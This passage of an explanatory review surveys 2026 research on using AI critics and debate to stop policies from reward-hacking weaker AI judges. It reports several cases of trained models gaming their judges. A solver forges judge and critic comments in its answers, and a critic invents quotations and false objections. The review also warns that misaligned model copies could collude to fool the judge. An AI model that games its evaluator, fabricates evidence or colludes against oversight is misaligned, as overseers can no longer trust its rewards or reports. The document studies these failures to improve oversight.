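3. The judge, which never changes, reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
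5. Training updates the policy in both roles, using about half of each batch for each.

In a longer version, the solver also writes a rebuttal before the judge decides.

After training, the developer uses only the solver's first answer and no longer needs the critic. So Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts, and they accept its lies as long as the solver learns to write correct answers.

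### Google DeepMind's results

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition-style math problems, and the judge could solve 66.7% of them on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the solution, and with a run that used the answer key for rewards. In the other runs, they used the answer key only to measure results.

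They defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It is closely related to Youden's index J:

MCC = J × √(a × (1 − a)) / σ

where *a* is the share of answers that are correct and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. MCC also depends on how good the policy is, but not by much. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, MCC only falls from 0.62 to 0.60 as the policy's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%.

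Without a critic, MCC fell steadily. The judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose and then leveled off.

| Source of rewards | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The two-point gain closes 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues call this percentage the performance gap recovered, but the weak-to-strong experiments measured the gap from the supervisor's own score. If we measure it from the judge's score of 66.7%, training with the judge alone recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%.

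The lack of a decline after the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did at 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to fake comments, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

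The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with only a critic.

### How much of this was due to the critic

To keep training stable, debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate. A whole debate run therefore contains roughly as much training as the first quarter of an equally long baseline run. Slower learning also delays hacking, so a baseline with the same low learning rate would show how much of the protection came from the critic. The lower rate is less likely to explain the benefit of the rebuttal, because debate with and without the rebuttal presumably used the same rate.

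The two-point gain is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs with varying settings, and one run with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

Debate also failed in preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques. The critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored long arguments. A judge that rejects nearly everything has a J close to 0, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

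Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and to write in bold and capital letters. It invented quotations when it faced the weakened judge. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to attack them anyway because only objections earned a reward. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe another team's experiment, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

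It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result when it approximated debate training by selecting from large pools of solutions and critiques. On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but selecting its most damaging critiques made no further measurable difference.

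The selection method may explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment selected solutions for each question separately, so its solver couldn't learn, over thousands of questions, what a fixed critic tends to miss. Its main tests also used only 28 questions, and the group warns that noise could hide a small benefit from a stronger critic.

### When a critic helps on code and logic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the quality of a judge's labels without training a policy on them. A stronger model wrote an answer, a second copy of that model critiqued it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike Google DeepMind's critic, this one could choose to agree with the answer. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?*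 (2026), the updated version of their post, added math.

The table shows each judge's macro-F1 score (out of 100), which averages its F1 scores on correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Answer alone | Answer with author's defense | Answer with one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
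| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | math | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | math | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | math | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

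Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare full debate with an answer that its author defends. In reinforcement learning, however, the judge usually sees the answer alone. Compared with that baseline, a critique clearly helped only in the first four rows. The math result for gpt-oss counts as a success only because the defense had misled the judge.

The size of the gains also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over a defended answer shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair on code.

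Critics mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings of the original study, debate reduced wrongly accepted answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with a defended answer, while wrongly rejected answers barely changed. These figures are apparently shares of all answers, so the drop is larger as a share of wrong answers alone. Elasky and colleagues later published the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong answers), which implies J rose by 26 to 29 points.

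Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate failed on code, the critic was about as good at this as the judge was alone. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of cases when it heard only the author's defense, but in 31% when it also heard a critic. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. The successful judges checked in at least 88% of cases with or without a critic.

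In one failed debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection.

The study has only five pairings, and both conditions fail in the same two, so it can't show how much each condition matters. The updated post also raises doubts about whether even the successful judges really check what the critic says. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Critics make mistakes on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues think their judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

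If so, a developer could use this kind of critic as the judge and drop the weaker model. That wouldn't work in Google DeepMind's setup, where the critic earns a reward for objecting to every answer, so its objections are little evidence that an answer is wrong unless the judge checks them.

### A weak critic and a stronger student

A critic can also be weaker than the model it criticizes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) proposes *on-policy critique distillation*. The strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises the answer with the comment in its prompt. If the comment passes a filter, training compares the strong model's predictions for each token of the original answer with and without the comment in the prompt. It then moves the predictions made without the comment toward those made with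 it.

In one experiment, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticized Phi-4 (14 billion) on 2,500 instruction-following examples. The larger model's average score on a separate test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In the other, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters criticized one with 4 billion on 129 science questions. Accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, but fell to 39.3% after ten.

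The supervision is stronger than the title suggests, because the filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct. That requires an answer key or another reliable check, which a developer could also use directly to assign rewards. The training results don't include a run with the same filter but no critic, so they don't show what the weak model added.

The tests without training raise a similar doubt. Phi-4 scored 61.6% on its first attempt at the instruction-following test and 72.1% after revising with the weak model's comments. It still scored 68.3% when revising with comments chosen because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one (where such comments existed). Much of the gain may therefore come from a second attempt, which the model could make without a critic. Bad comments did more harm on hard science questions. At least one of the model's four attempts was correct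 on 74.7% of questions without comments, 77.3% with ordinary comments and 68.2% with the worst ones.

### Updating the judge from an expert's comments

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider a different problem, in which an expert can judge the work well but has time to read only a small part of it. The expert is stronger than the policy, and the judge that provides the everyday rewards is about as strong as the policy.

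Both settings used a model as the expert, in place of a person. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and judged them, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and judged them, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

The best method fine-tunes the judge on the expert's written assessments, then trains the policy against it for a few hundred steps. The expert assesses a fresh sample of the policy's work, and the judge trains on those assessments before the next round. Another method takes less compute because it leaves the judge's weights unchanged and uses the expert's comments to write a better grading rubric.

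Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. They defined the possible improvement as the gain from using the expert's score as the reward for every answer. This gain was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on expert comments | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert assessments | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
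| Fine-tuning on expert assessments | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert's written comments made the story judge harder to exploit. When the researchers trained the judge only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. With the same amount of data, a judge trained on only the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. This fits Liu and colleagues' results with judges that copied a large model's reasoning.

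As in that study, however, the judge and the expert that trained it may share a flaw. Ye and Benton couldn't have detected one, because they measured success by that expert's scores. They also ran each method only once or twice.

### Is a flaw easier to recognize than to find?

Debate depends on the judge being able to recognize a flaw that it couldn't find itself. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the stronger models in each pair were all better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly assessed 76% to 91% of the answers they checked. But a model that approved all its own answers would already be right 60% to 74% of the time, so the result shows only that these models notice some of their errors. The figures also don't cover the judges, which were the weaker models.

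Kenton and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by training only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to identify correct and incorrect solutions well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the weak judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to spot wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge.

They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent or too stubborn. The task may also be harder than it looks, because the judge has to rule on the final answer. Even if a critic shows that one step of a solution is wrong, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out.

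*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate didn't help.

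AI judges showed no consistent benefit. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. AI judges that already know most of the answers have less to gain, so the comparison with people isn't quite fair. The human result is also modest, since guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time.

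### A persuasive critic can mislead the judge

If a judge can't tell a real flaw from an invented one, a persuasive critic could make its verdicts worse. The false quotations in Google DeepMind's experiment show that training can produce such a critic. Carro and colleagues also found signs that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed when panels mixed different models.

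Better instructions help the judge somewhat. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that can read images. Telling them to judge conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers with plausible explanations by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. Conservative judging protects against a persuasive solver, but it would make the judge an easier target for a critic that invents flaws. Answering first could protect against both, but a weak judge often can't answer the question.

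Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's lies don't matter if the solver still learns to give correct answers. This can work as long as J stays above 0. Suppose a real flaw persuades the judge 80% of the time and an invented one 50% of the time. The judge then accepts 50% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3, and training should still move the solver in the right direction. If invented flaws become as persuasive as real ones, J falls to 0 and the solver can't learn from the judge's verdicts.

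The reply also assumes that both sides try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge, so they would start debate training before a model becomes misaligned. A developer can watch for persuasive bluffing by testing the judge throughout training on questions with known answers and recording how often it still accepts correct and wrong answers after the critic argues against them.
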